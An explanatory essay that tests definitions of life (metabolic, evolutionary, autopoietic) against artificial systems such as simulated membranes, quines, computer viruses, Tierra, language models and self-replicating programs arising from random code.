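# Artificial systems and the criteria of life: metabolism, reproduction, evolution and evolutionary algorithms

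## What do scientists and philosophers mean by life?

Biologists and philosophers usually distinguish living things by a few criteria. A living thing has a metabolism, meaning it uses energy and matter to build and maintain its body. It also reproduces and belongs to a population that evolves by natural selection. Artificial life is the study of life by building or simulating lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry. Researchers in the field have written programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for a computer's resources. AI developers use a related technique to breed solutions to problems instead of designing them. Whether any such system is alive, and whether that would matter morally or for safety, depends first on what "life" means, which experts disagree about.

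In 2011 the biologist Edward Trifonov sorted the vocabulary of 123 published definitions of life into nine groups of terms and concluded that two of the groups were enough to define life as "self-reproduction with variations". A computer virus that copies itself from machine to machine, with small changes in its code each time, meets this definition. Many people will still feel sure that it is not alive, though they may disagree about why. Some may object that it is made of the wrong material, and others that it cannot copy itself without a computer, although an influenza virus cannot copy itself without a cell either.

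### Traits and metabolism

Textbooks mostly define life by a list of properties, typically energy use, growth and development, reproduction, homeostasis (keeping a steady internal state) and evolutionary adaptation. Abbott and Persson (2026), in *The problem of defining life*, point out that this list mixes properties of individuals with properties of populations. Nothing satisfies the whole list, because a single rabbit can grow but cannot adapt by evolution, and a population does not develop from embryo to adult.

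The list also gives odd results for some cases. A mule is sterile, so it cannot reproduce. A dormant seed does not grow and responds to little. A flame grows, uses energy and spreads. Cleland and Chyba (2002) argue in *Defining ‘Life’* that anyone who calls a counterexample unimportant is relying on a further criterion that the definition leaves out. This applies to dismissing the mule as an unimportant exception.

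A metabolic definition relies on a single item from the list. It counts the sterile mule as alive and excludes the virus, which has no metabolism of its own. But it has trouble excluding fire, since a flame takes in fuel and oxygen, gives off waste and holds its shape while the matter in it changes. Thermodynamic definitions, which pick out systems that build order while shedding disorder into their surroundings, have the same difficulty with crystals. A stricter notion of metabolism, called autopoiesis, requires a system to produce the parts that do the producing, and it is better at excluding both fire and crystals.

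Frozen seeds are a hard case for the view that life requires metabolism. Dupré (2025), in *The Meaning of ‘Life’*, holds that every living thing is a process, something that must keep changing in order to persist. He thinks this is necessary for life but far from sufficient, since coastal erosion and price inflation are processes too. A sleeping dog qualifies because trillions of chemical events go on inside it. A dog in which nothing at all is going on is, he writes, a deep-frozen dead dog. But a seed in liquid nitrogen also has almost nothing going on inside it, and it may well germinate after thawing. To count the seed as alive, a defender of metabolism has to appeal to what it could do rather than what it is doing.

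### Evolution

The other large family of definitions starts from natural selection. In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions that do not depend on any particular chemistry. The members of a population must differ in their traits (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in those traits (heredity), and the differences must cause some members to leave more offspring than others (differential reproduction).

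Natural selection requires heredity, as a small calculation shows. Suppose half a population is type A and half is type B, and in each generation every A leaves two offspring and every B leaves one. If offspring are the same type as their parents, the share of A rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, and reaches 1,024/1,025 after ten generations. If a coin toss decides each newborn's type instead, the share of A stays near 1/2, no matter how many offspring each A leaves.

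Biologists call the information that passes to offspring the genotype, and the body or behaviour it produces the phenotype. Selection acts on phenotypes, and its effects last because offspring inherit genotypes. In animals the two are different things, such as a DNA sequence and a wing, but Cleland and Chyba note that in a world of naked RNA molecules the same molecule would be both. For a program that copies itself, the code is the natural candidate for the genotype, and what the code does when it runs is the phenotype. In an evolutionary algorithm, people deliberately set up Lewontin's conditions. A computer repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions, which may be strings of numbers, engineering designs or whole programs, and keeps those that score best on a measure that people have chosen.

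The best-known evolutionary definition of life, "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", came from a panel that NASA convened, and the biochemist Gerald Joyce published it in 1994. It excludes flames and crystals, which pass on no accumulating variation, and counts seeds as alive. The famous counterexample is the mule, which is alive but almost always sterile. *Do I Not Live?* (2012), a post on the physicist Sean Carroll's blog, makes the same point against Trifonov, arguing that if someone built an organism as complicated and lifelike as any animal but unable to reproduce, it would be silly to call it non-living.

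Defenders answer that evolution characterises life as a whole, not each living thing. The NASA panel chose the word "system" so that a single rabbit could be alive without being an example of life by itself. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, similarly argues that the "mule's problem" rests on a mistake, because life is a collective phenomenon. *The essence of life* (2016) goes further and splits the definition into two parts, one for the form that evolves and one for the individual entity.

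This is a reasonable move, but it doesn't explain what makes the individual mule alive. Descent from an evolving lineage is not enough, because termite mounds and smartphones also owe their existence to evolved lineages, as Dupré observes, and nobody thinks they are alive. The obvious addition is metabolism, but that brings back the problems of the flame and the frozen seed.

People ordinarily consider mules and seeds alive and flames and crystals not alive, but they disagree about viruses. The table shows the result of applying each definition literally to a single individual of each kind.

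| Case | Textbook list, every trait required | Metabolism | NASA wording | Self-reproduction with variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mule | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Virus | Out | Out | In, unless "self-sustained" excludes it | In, if copying by a host cell counts |
| Flame | Out | In, on a loose reading | Out | Out |
| Crystal | Out | Out, but in on some thermodynamic definitions | Out | Out |
| Dormant seed | Out while dormant | Out while dormant | In | In |
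| Computer virus | Out | Out | Out, as not chemical | In, if copying by a host computer counts |

The evolutionary definitions work best, and the mule is the only case they clearly get wrong. They disagree with one another about the computer virus because of a single word.

### The word "chemical"

Trifonov's formula and the NASA wording both rest on reproduction with inherited variation, but only NASA's includes the word "chemical". Because of that word, a self-copying program counts as alive under Trifonov's formula but not under NASA's. This difference comes from how the definitions are worded, not from any finding about programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* makes a similar point about silicon-based life. If we stipulate that life means "carbon-based reproducing entities", we rule out silicon-based life by definition, but we don't persuade anyone who doubted the stipulation.

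The chemist Steven Benner defends the word in a *Q&A* on life, synthetic biology and risk (2010), saying that the definition reflects what its makers believe to be possible. They can imagine life of pure energy, and would revise the definition at once if they met such a creature and it talked to them, but they exclude such life because they do not believe it could exist. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* (2025) adopts Benner's term for this, a "definition-theory", meaning a theory contained in a definition. So a person who cites the NASA wording to show that software cannot be alive is citing a belief about software, and would need separate grounds for it.

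The definition also leaves unclear what "chemical" excludes. Abbott and Persson object that almost anything could count as a chemical system, and even a computer is made of chemicals. They also call the wording too narrow, because artificial cells are unlikely to have undergone Darwinian evolution. This second objection seems to misread the definition, which requires a capacity to evolve, not a history of evolution. Some theorists do require that history as well. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) concludes that if life requires a past of evolution in an ecosystem, then building a living thing from scratch is a contradiction in terms, whatever the materials.

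The term "self-sustained" can also be used to exclude programs. Benner explains that the panel meant that a living thing may need sustenance, but not an intelligent keeper to supply it. This seems a firmer reason to exclude them, since programs run on machines that people power and repair. But it would also exclude the domesticated silkworm moth, which is certainly alive but cannot survive without keepers.

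### Doing without a definition

Cleland and Chyba think it is premature to define life. A definition, they argue, analyses a concept we already have. That works for "bachelor", because human convention alone settles who is a bachelor, but it fails for natural kinds, categories whose membership depends on how nature is. Before molecular theory, anyone trying to define water could only list its observable properties, such as being wet, odourless and able to quench thirst, and argue over which were essential. Alchemists, who had no such theory, called nitric acid "strong water". Chemists settled the question by discovering that water is H₂O, which no one could have learned by reflecting on the word. We lack a comparable theory of living systems, so we are in the same position as the alchemists. If life turns out not to be a natural kind, Cleland and Chyba add, its definition will always be a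 matter of linguistic choice.

Other sceptics do not expect a theory to settle the definition of life. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2011 that defining the everyday concept is impossible, because everyday concepts lack necessary and sufficient conditions, and that choosing one scientific definition for everybody is pointless, because each discipline can have its own. Carlos Mariscal and W. Ford Doolittle proposed in 2020 that we treat life on Earth as one historical individual, consisting of the last universal common ancestor and its descendants. A program would then not be part of that individual, however it behaved, because it does not descend from that ancestor.

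The usual reply is that people who search for life, or try to make it, cannot wait. In 1976 an experiment on the two Viking landers looked for microbial metabolism on Mars and gave a positive signal. The head of the biology team later wrote that those data alone would almost certainly have passed for presumptive evidence of biology. But another instrument found no organic molecules, and most scientists rejected the biological interpretation. Cleland and Chyba note that nobody had intended this second instrument as a test for life. Scientists nevertheless used it as one, which meant relying on a biochemical definition of life. Later work suggested that the instrument would have missed around a million bacterial cells per gram of soil.

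The episode supports both sides. Every life-detection instrument is built around some definition of life, so astrobiologists rely on one whether or not they state it, and an unexamined definition can mislead them badly. But they need a test they can run, and Cleland's later work offers "tentative criteria" for that purpose, open to revision. Synthetic biologists already work in much the same way. *Theoretical perspective on synthetic man-made life* (2023) concedes that nobody has found properties individually necessary and jointly sufficient for life, and starts from metabolism, information and a compartment to hold them, because researchers cite these most. If that is all a "working definition" means, the sceptics have little reason to object.

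### Clusters and degrees

Another response is to keep the traits without requiring every living thing to have all of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games share no single feature, only overlapping similarities like those within a family, and several philosophers similarly treat life as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together. Emily Parke, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, instead compares definitions by whether they apply first to individuals or to collectives, whether they require a particular material or only a way of functioning, and whether they draw a sharp line or allow degrees. For software, the choice between material and function matters most.

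For *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked scholars in biology, physics, computer science and other fields to define life in about three sentences, and collected 68 definitions. Three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) then scored how well each pair of definitions agreed, from −1 for incompatible frameworks to 1 for full alignment. Each model scored every pair six times. The researchers averaged the 18 scores for each pair and grouped the definitions by similarity.

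The definitions fell into eight clusters. The largest contains 24 definitions, which describe life as a self-maintaining, goal-directed system that processes information. The next contains 21, which describe it as self-organisation driven by a flow of energy. The two clusters built around self-replication contain only 11 definitions in total, which is surprisingly few given the standing of the NASA definition. Of all the definitions, 54% treat life as a matter of degree.

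These figures describe people Bender and colleagues picked by hand, including two of the paper's authors, and they do not claim that the sample is representative. The clusters also depend on the model used. Individual models produced between seven and eleven, and the groupings from all three matched on whether to put two definitions together or apart in only 54% of pairs. Bender and colleagues conclude that the definitions form a continuous landscape. Perhaps they do, but opinions about a thing can vary gradually even when the thing itself has a sharp boundary. They also suggest that current language models might fall between the clusters on cognition and on self-replicating information, while lacking material autonomy and self-maintenance. This is a conjecture, and they did not score any AI system.

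Abbott and Persson scored things instead of opinions. They gathered about 30 criteria from textbooks and the research literature and marked 32 entities, from zebrafish and yeast to prions, snowflakes and memes, as meeting each criterion or not. They propose no finished definition, only a method that others can repeat with better lists. Organisms mostly grouped together and non-living things mostly grouped apart from them. Red blood cells and sperm, which met 14 or 15 criteria, landed among the organisms. Viruses, with 12 or 13, landed among the non-living. (In an informal survey of 40 biologists at their university, opinion on viruses split almost exactly in half.)

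They then tested how well the criteria could reproduce the ordinary labels of living and non-living. When they counted doubtful cases such as viruses and sperm as non-living, feeding and homeostasis alone were enough to sort every entity correctly. When they counted the same cases as living, a statistical classifier got 14 of 32 right. Calling everything alive would have got 24 right, so the failure is probably due partly to fitting so many overlapping criteria to so few cases. The success is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it depended on deciding beforehand that viruses are not alive.

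The evolutionary criteria did badly. Undergoing natural selection correlated weakly with being alive under one labelling (0.40) and slightly negatively under the other (−0.15), presumably because several things that nobody calls living can also evolve. Metabolism had a correlation of 0.83 when the doubtful cases counted as non-living. None of the 32 entities is a program or a robot. To add a computer virus, someone would have to decide whether drawing electricity through a host machine counts as feeding.

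## Does any software have a metabolism?

Whether a computer virus's use of its host's electricity counts as metabolism depends on how strictly we define the word. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes three senses of metabolism, each more demanding than the last.

In the weakest sense, having a metabolism means needing energy to exist, as every running program does. Supporters of strong artificial life, the thesis that some computational systems are literally alive and not just models of life, point out that virtual creatures vanish if someone unplugs the computers. But an active volcano also needs energy to exist, so needing energy is little evidence of life.

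A stronger sense of metabolism requires an energy budget. An individual collects or receives a finite amount of energy, uses it for its activities, and dies when it can get no more. Programmers often simulate this. In the 1990s computer game *Creatures*, small animals called norns have a virtual biochemistry of 255 "chemicals", including a model of glucose metabolism, and they have to eat. Boden objects that there is no actual glucose. A norn's hunger is a number in memory, and the computer draws electricity whether the norn is starving or full.

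In the strongest sense of metabolism, the one biologists normally have in mind, an organism uses its energy to build and maintain its own body as well as to behave. Boden argues that this requires chemistry. An organism cannot create matter from nothing, so it has to make its molecules out of what it takes in. Its body tends towards disorder, like every physical thing, so it has to keep exchanging energy with its surroundings. Evolution favours organisms that store energy, because they survive shortages that kill others. To store energy, an organism has to convert it into some substance, break that substance down again and get rid of the waste. Virtual creatures do none of this, because they have no physical bodies.

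Boden grants that the simplest conceivable organisms would take energy directly from their surroundings whenever they needed it, much as a computer relies on a wall socket. So being plugged in does not disqualify a program, but it still falls short because it uses none of that energy to make itself.

It is also unclear why the making has to be biochemical. In 1998 Boden excluded robots "as currently envisaged". The journal version (Boden 1999) excludes all non-biochemical robots, and in *Alien life* (Boden 2003) she equates metabolism with "biochemical fine-tuning". Her argument shows that a living thing must process matter, but a machine that smelted metal and made its own spare parts would also do that.

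### A membrane that repairs itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela tried to define self-making without mentioning particular chemicals. Beer observes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that most scientific answers to "what is life?" list either its material components or its typical characteristics. Maturana and Varela instead described how the processes in a living thing are related. They called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. In an autopoietic system, a network of processes produces components that keep regenerating the network and mark the system off from its surroundings as a unit.

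McMullin (2000), in *Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis*, summarises autopoiesis roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation", meaning that a set of molecules help to make one another and also make the boundary that confines them. In a cell, for example, the enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it makes cars and not car factories. The cell's reactions would not qualify in a test tube either, because they did not make the glass that confines them.

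Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the definition with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Three kinds of particle move about on a grid: raw material, which they called substrate (S), a catalyst (K) and links (L). Battle, in *Artificial Life as Controlled Disequilibrium*, writes the rules as three reactions:

- **Composition:** K + 2S → K + L. The catalyst turns two substrate particles into a link and is itself unchanged.
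- **Disintegration:** L → 2S. A link falls apart into two substrate particles.
- **Concatenation:** Lₙ + L → Lₙ₊₁. A free link bonds to a chain of links and makes it longer.

In one run that Battle describes, the catalyst makes a link at the first time step, and by the third some links have begun to bond. At the eighth step a chain nearly surrounds the catalyst, but one link sits at too sharp an angle to bond with its neighbour, since the rules allow only obtuse angles. By the sixteenth step that link has disintegrated, the remaining links have bonded again, and the chain has closed into a membrane.

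Substrate can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and the free links cannot, so the catalyst keeps making links inside. When a link in the membrane disintegrates, a free link can drift into the gap and bond there. The membrane keeps the free links close enough to make these repairs, which in turn prevent them from escaping.

Self-repair in the 1974 model was harder to reproduce than the published description suggested. McMullin (1997) compared the algorithm with the results printed beside it and found significant discrepancies. He then examined unpublished source code for an early version of the model and found an interaction that no description had mentioned. McMullin and Varela (1997) call it chain-based bond inhibition and report that self-repair depends on it. It stops free links next to the membrane from bonding to one another, which would make them clump together inside and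 leave them unable to move to a hole. The model can repair itself with this interaction, but the three published reactions alone are not enough.

The catalyst, K, is also a problem, because the definition requires the network to produce its own components and none of the three reactions produces the catalyst. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry* (2002), which McMullin supervised, von Kamp argues that the entities in the original model are not autopoietic. His extended version adds autocatalysis and membranes that grow and divide, and he considers its entities autopoietic. But he concludes that autopoiesis is too ambiguous a concept to be the best starting point for defining life.

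Battle makes the larger claim that the simulation has a goal, which is to survive. He rebuilt the model with particles moving in continuous space. It averaged 12.46 links with bonding switched on and 17.56 with it switched off, because a membrane slows the flow of substrate to the catalyst. In a simplified version that tracked only the numbers of particles, the number of links inside the membrane settled at about 6.6 regardless of how much substrate there was at the start. Battle treats this stability as a sign of an internal goal.

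But the rates in the simplified version seem to guarantee that result. If L is the number of links, substrate enters at a rate of 1/(L + 1). Links decay at a rate of 0.01 × L, and replacing each one uses two substrate particles, so upkeep consumes substrate at a rate of 0.02 × L. Inflow equals consumption when L(L + 1) = 50, so L ≈ 6.6. The amount of substrate outside isn't in the equation, so it could not have affected the answer.

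Maturana and Varela did not think their simulation was alive, because they held that a living system has to be autopoietic in physical space, and the simulated particles exist only in a computer's memory. The membrane needs repair only because the program includes a disintegration rule. Unlike decay in a cell, this rule can be deleted, and a finished membrane would then last without repair for as long as the program ran.

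A fuller picture of what a minimal living chemistry would need comes from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who proposed a theoretical model called the chemoton in 1971. It has three coupled subsystems:

- **A metabolic cycle** takes in nutrients, gives off waste and makes more of its own ingredients on each turn. It also makes raw materials for the other two subsystems.
- **A template**, a long chain molecule, copies itself from units that the cycle supplies.
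- **A membrane** encloses everything. Its molecules form from a material that the cycle makes and a by-product that the template releases as it is copying itself.

Because of that by-product, the membrane can grow only as fast as the template copies itself, and the template can copy itself only as fast as the cycle supplies units. Once all three have doubled, the sphere divides in two. The chemistry keeps them in proportion without a controller. The 1974 model has a membrane but no template, and its only catalyst comes from outside the network.

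Real cells have a similar circularity. Hofmeyr divides the processes in a cell into three classes that produce one another, so the cell makes all of its own machinery. Enzymes drive the chemistry of metabolism. The fluid inside the cell provides the conditions in which new proteins fold into working enzymes and transporters. Transporters in the membrane keep that fluid at the right composition.

### Four machines and their upkeep

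Among the 32 entities that Abbott and Persson scored, the ones with a metabolism were exactly the ones that grew and responded to stimuli. Software can have some of these traits without the others. A chatbot responds to almost anything a person types, but that is no evidence that it maintains itself. The table applies Boden's three senses of metabolism to four kinds of machine.

| System | What needs upkeep | Who does it | What happens when upkeep stops | Senses it meets |
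|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program competing for processor time | Its code in memory | The computer's hardware, and the people who run it | The running program disappears, but any saved copy survives | Energy dependence |
| Language model on a server | The model's files, the chips and the cooling | Data-centre staff and their equipment | The running copy stops, and staff can load the file on another machine | Energy dependence |
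| Agent that pays for its own computing | The same things, and a bank balance | The hosting company, which the agent pays | The company shuts it down, and anyone with a saved copy can restart it | Energy dependence, and an energy budget if money counts |
| Robot that recharges itself | Its battery and its body | The robot charges the battery, and people repair the body | It stands still until someone charges it | Energy dependence and an energy budget |

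Tierra, an artificial world of self-copying programs, is the best-known example of programs that compete for a computer's resources. Processor time is a better stand-in for energy than a norn's hunger, since it is really scarce and using it consumes power. But a program that receives none does not starve, because its code stays in memory and resumes from the same instruction when its turn comes. Ordinary computer memory does lose its contents within seconds unless the hardware keeps rewriting them, but the memory circuits do this whether the program is running or waiting.

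A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to produce text. It is hard to say whether the individual would be the file, one running copy of it, or a single conversation, and a server may handle many conversations at once. None of these has its own energy supply. Answering questions does nothing to preserve the weights, which would last just as long on an unused disk.

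Boden was writing long before language models could earn and spend money. Suppose that an agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools, earns money online and rents the servers it runs on. Its bank balance works something like an energy store. The agent can save in good times and spend on whatever it needs, and it stops running if the money runs out. Boden describes the substances in which cells hold energy as a "currency". But she requires actual stores of energy, and a bank balance only lets the agent buy energy that others hold.

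Bodily upkeep is a harder test for the agent because it does none of the rebuilding itself. Its rent pays a technician to replace a disk. People also pay others to grow their food, but their own cells turn that food into muscle and blood.

Robots are the clearest case of an energy budget. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, that moved about the floor and periodically stopped to recharge their batteries. They used real energy to move and replaced it through their own behaviour. Boden accepts that such robots could count as alive in the energy-budget sense. But many robot vacuum cleaners also recharge themselves, and recharging does not repair worn parts, so there is reason to doubt that this sense is strong enough.

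Some researchers count much less than this as self-maintenance. In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) corrupted some of an image classifier's training data and added a filter to detect and quarantine the corrupted data. They compare the filter to an immune system. The comparison fits in one respect, since both can do harm when they are too aggressive. But the filter only protects the classifier's accuracy. Training on bad data makes the classifier's answers worse but doesn't make its file any more likely to degrade.

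### Acting for one's own sake

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential answer in the 1960s to the question of why it matters who does the upkeep. An organism's material is always breaking down, and the organism exists only because its own activity keeps replacing that material. If the activity stops, the organism ceases to exist, whereas a parked car is still a car. Jonas inferred that an organism has a stake in what happens to it. Food is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would die without it, whatever anyone else wants from the bacterium. A thermostat also has a target, but somebody else chose it, and the thermostat will still exist if the room gets cold.

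The philosopher Daniel Nicholson draws a similar contrast, writing that machines "exist independently of the activities they engage in". Bich and Arnellos, in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, argue that autopoiesis requires this intrinsic instability as well as self-production. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo called the condition precariousness. A network is precarious if its component processes would run down without the rest of the network, other physical conditions being equal. Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the argument to AI in 2009. They held that giving a robot a body and senses does not give it goals of its own, because it does not produce and sustain itself, and its designers decide what counts as success.

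A candle flame also ceases to exist when it stops burning, but few people believe that it burns for its own sake. Di Paolo's work suggests a reply to this objection. He argued that autopoiesis alone is too crude because a system either has it or lacks it, so it can't account for a system doing better or worse. A living thing also has to detect that it is approaching its limits and act to avoid them. A bacterium does this by swimming towards sugar, but a flame does nothing about its shrinking candle. This reply distinguishes a flame from a living thing, but it makes regulation as important as precariousness, and software can regulate things very well.

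A programmer could easily make software precarious by writing a program that erases itself unless it completes a task every hour. But the danger comes from the erasing routine, and removing that routine makes the program safe. A bacterium needs no extra mechanism to make it fall apart. All software is precarious over decades because hard disks decay, but its own activity does not usually keep it going.

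Frozen seeds also complicate this argument, because they can stop all activity and later resume it without ceasing to exist. Boden allows for such pauses, but Maturana and Varela hold that a living system that loses autopoiesis is dead. A defender of Jonas might say that freezing suspends decay along with activity, while a seed that stopped all activity in warm, wet soil would soon rot. This seems right, but it means that the difference between a seed and a switched-off computer depends partly on temperature and time.

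Even if the argument succeeds, "for its own sake" may mean only that some outcomes help the organism to persist and others don't. Whether anything feels good or bad to the organism is a separate question, although some philosophers think feeling requires metabolism. Calling an AI agent autonomous doesn't show that it has a metabolism either, because an agent can choose its own steps for a week without making any part of itself. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, also found no agreement within artificial life on what defines the word.

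### Chemistry or organisation?

Functionalists reply that life depends on how a thing is organised, not on what it is made of. Christopher Langton, who organised the first artificial life conference in 1987, called life "a property of the organization of matter". Maturana and Varela's definition partly supports this view, because it mentions processes and relations but no chemicals. If the same relations held among other components, a functionalist would ask what the system lacked that life requires.

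Boden considers whether we could drop metabolism from the list of vital properties. She answers that biology keeps confirming its importance, and that the only reason to drop it is a functionalist view that assumes the conclusion. But that charge also applies to her own argument. Biology has confirmed that metabolism is essential to organisms on Earth, which all share an ancestor, and a functionalist doesn't deny that.

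Someone who thinks that artefacts cannot metabolise would have to reconsider if a machine took in raw materials, made and replaced all its own parts, and fell apart when it stopped. Maturana and Varela allowed that people could make a living system, though they were thinking of biochemical systems that form themselves under the right conditions. An automated factory that mined its own ore and built its own chips and motors would also satisfy Jonas's argument, which depends on self-production and decay, not on carbon. Boden's 1999 wording would still exclude the factory, which seems hard to justify. If AI software ran the factory, the metabolism would belong to the whole factory, and the software would be more like one of its organs.

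Functionalists who think a purely virtual thing could be alive need a different kind of example. One candidate is the glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five switched-on cells that re-forms one square away diagonally every four steps, though no cell moves. *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004) analyses it in autopoietic terms. Battle doubts that such patterns qualify, because they have no clear boundary. If a glider does meet the definition, many people would take that as a reason to reject the definition.

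Such functionalists would be wrong if something had all the organisation of a living cell but was not alive. Maturana and Varela thought they had built something close to this in 1974. A functionalist could insist that their simulated membrane is alive, but that is hard to believe of a few particles on a grid. A better reply is that the simulation leaves out part of a cell's organisation, because the computer applies the rules and supplies the power, and nothing on the grid maintains the computer. But then a program would need to maintain its own hardware to have the organisation of a cell.

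## Can a program reproduce?

Computers copy data easily, but this doesn't show that software is better at reproducing than at metabolising. Nobody thinks that a photograph reproduces when someone copies it to another folder. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine like itself. Most later work on self-reproducing programs starts from his answer.

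### Von Neumann's automaton

A machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint seems to face a regress. Its offspring will need a blueprint too, so the blueprint apparently has to include a picture of the blueprint, which has to include a smaller picture, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use one description in two different ways. His design has four parts:

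- **The constructor** reads a description and builds whatever it describes.
- **The copier** duplicates a description, symbol by symbol, without interpreting it.
- **The controller** operates the constructor and the copier in the right order.
- **The description** is a long string of symbols that specifies the other three parts, but not itself.

To reproduce the whole machine, the controller first has the constructor follow the description as instructions, which yields a new constructor, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the description as plain data. Finally, it attaches the duplicate to the new machine and starts it. If A, B and C are the constructor, copier and controller, and φ(X) is the description of X, then A + B + C + φ(A + B + C) produces another A + B + C + φ(A + B + C). The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without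 interpreting it.

Von Neumann worked this out on an imaginary grid of cells, similar to the Game of Life. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in such systems the rule for changing states is simple and general, and the constructor is part of the replicator's own pattern. The grid therefore supplies something like laws of physics, and the replicator does the constructing. Biologists later found that cells similarly use DNA in two ways, reading it to make proteins and separately copying it for their offspring.

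This arrangement allows inherited variation. If the copier gets one symbol wrong, the offspring has a normal body, because the constructor worked from the original description, but it carries the altered description. It then builds its own offspring from that altered description and passes on a copy. Damage to a machine's body is not inherited in this way, because the next generation's bodies are built from the description. Many copying errors would ruin the constructor and end the line. But the description can also specify extra equipment that reproduction doesn't need, and errors in that part can change the equipment in later generations without preventing reproduction.

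Crystals copy a pattern more directly, as atoms settle into positions set by the layer beneath. If the crystal breaks, both pieces can keep growing, and some defects pass from layer to layer. But atoms have only a few stable arrangements, and most departures from them disappear or stop the growth, so a crystal has little variation to pass on. A string of 100 symbols from a four-letter alphabet has about 10⁶⁰ possible versions, and a copier can duplicate any of them equally well. Cells also copy DNA by using each strand as a template, but almost any DNA sequence is stable enough to copy, and a cell can build quite different things from different sequences.

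### Programs that print or spread themselves

Programmers have a small version of von Neumann's solution called a quine, a program whose output is its own text. A program that simply prints a quotation of itself runs into the same regress as the blueprint. An instruction in English shows the way out:

*Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*

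Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the whole line again. The words in quotation marks serve as the description, and the words before them as the machine. If someone adds "please" to the start of the quoted part, it appears in both halves of the output and in every later generation. If they add it only to the unquoted part, it disappears after one generation, like damage to the body of von Neumann's machine.

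A quine only produces text, but the text does nothing until someone runs it. A computer virus gets run by attaching itself to programs that people already use. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into other programs. Most viruses of the time added their code to a program's file and changed its startup information, so that the virus ran first and the program then ran as usual. Some stayed in memory afterwards and infected other programs as the user opened them. Many also marked each infected file and checked for the mark, because repeated infection would have made the file grow until someone noticed.

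Spafford compared computer viruses with a list of nine properties of life and found that they fit several of them well. A virus stores a description of itself, alters its surroundings to help it spread and often works on many different machines. The number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. But he denied that viruses have a metabolism, since the computer would use the same energy to run a game. He also denied that they evolve, because programmers had written the changes that distinguished one virus from another.

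Spafford also had doubts about whether computer viruses reproduce, because the computer does the copying. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a Xerox machine. People could follow the blueprints to build a machine and use it to copy the blueprints, but we would not say that the blueprints had reproduced. He concluded that viruses are not alive, and that no refinement could make them alive without drastically changing what we mean by "life". The physicist Stephen Hawking took the opposite view in the same year, as Watts (1994) reported in *Hawking says computer virus is form of life*.

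The blueprint comparison shows less than Spafford suggests. DNA can't copy itself either, and needs a cell's enzymes. A bacterium contains both the DNA and the enzymes, whereas a computer virus is only a description, but that is also nearly true of an influenza virus. A blueprint is copied only when somebody decides to copy it, but a computer virus makes the computer copy it whether or not the owner wants this, so the virus's own code explains much of why more copies exist later.

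### Replicators from random code

People wrote the viruses that Spafford studied and the first self-copying program in Tierra. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying programs could arise without a human author. They filled a computer's memory with 2¹⁷ (131,072) programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs were in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a random program contains two or three on average and does very little.

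The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end and ran the result as a single program. It then cut the result in half and returned both halves to the population, which the researchers call a soup. Code and data share the same space, so a running program can overwrite itself or its partner. If a program S happens to copy itself over its partner F, the soup contains one more S (S + F → 2S). There was no fitness function, and nothing rewarded programs for copying.

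In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of interaction. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the soup's contents, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. They also ran several controls.

| Type of run | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a mutation rate of 0.024% | 16,000 | 40% |
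| No mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| No mutation, and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard, but stopped early | 128 | 3 in 1,000 |
| One hand-written replicator added at the start | 128 | 22% |

The runs without mutation show that random changes to bytes are not necessary. The short runs suggest that replicators were rarely present from the start, though the 3 in 1,000 is an underestimate because the soup often destroys a lone replicator before it can spread. If other replicators are about as fragile as the hand-written one, around 14 of the 1,000 soups had one at or near the start (3 ÷ 0.22), which is still far too few to explain the 40%.

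Whether replicators arise depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of the language Forth, one byte is enough to make a trivial replicator, and replicators took over almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, produced no replicators even after billions of executions. The shortest one that the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long. They designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose there either, although hand-written replicators spread quickly in both versions.

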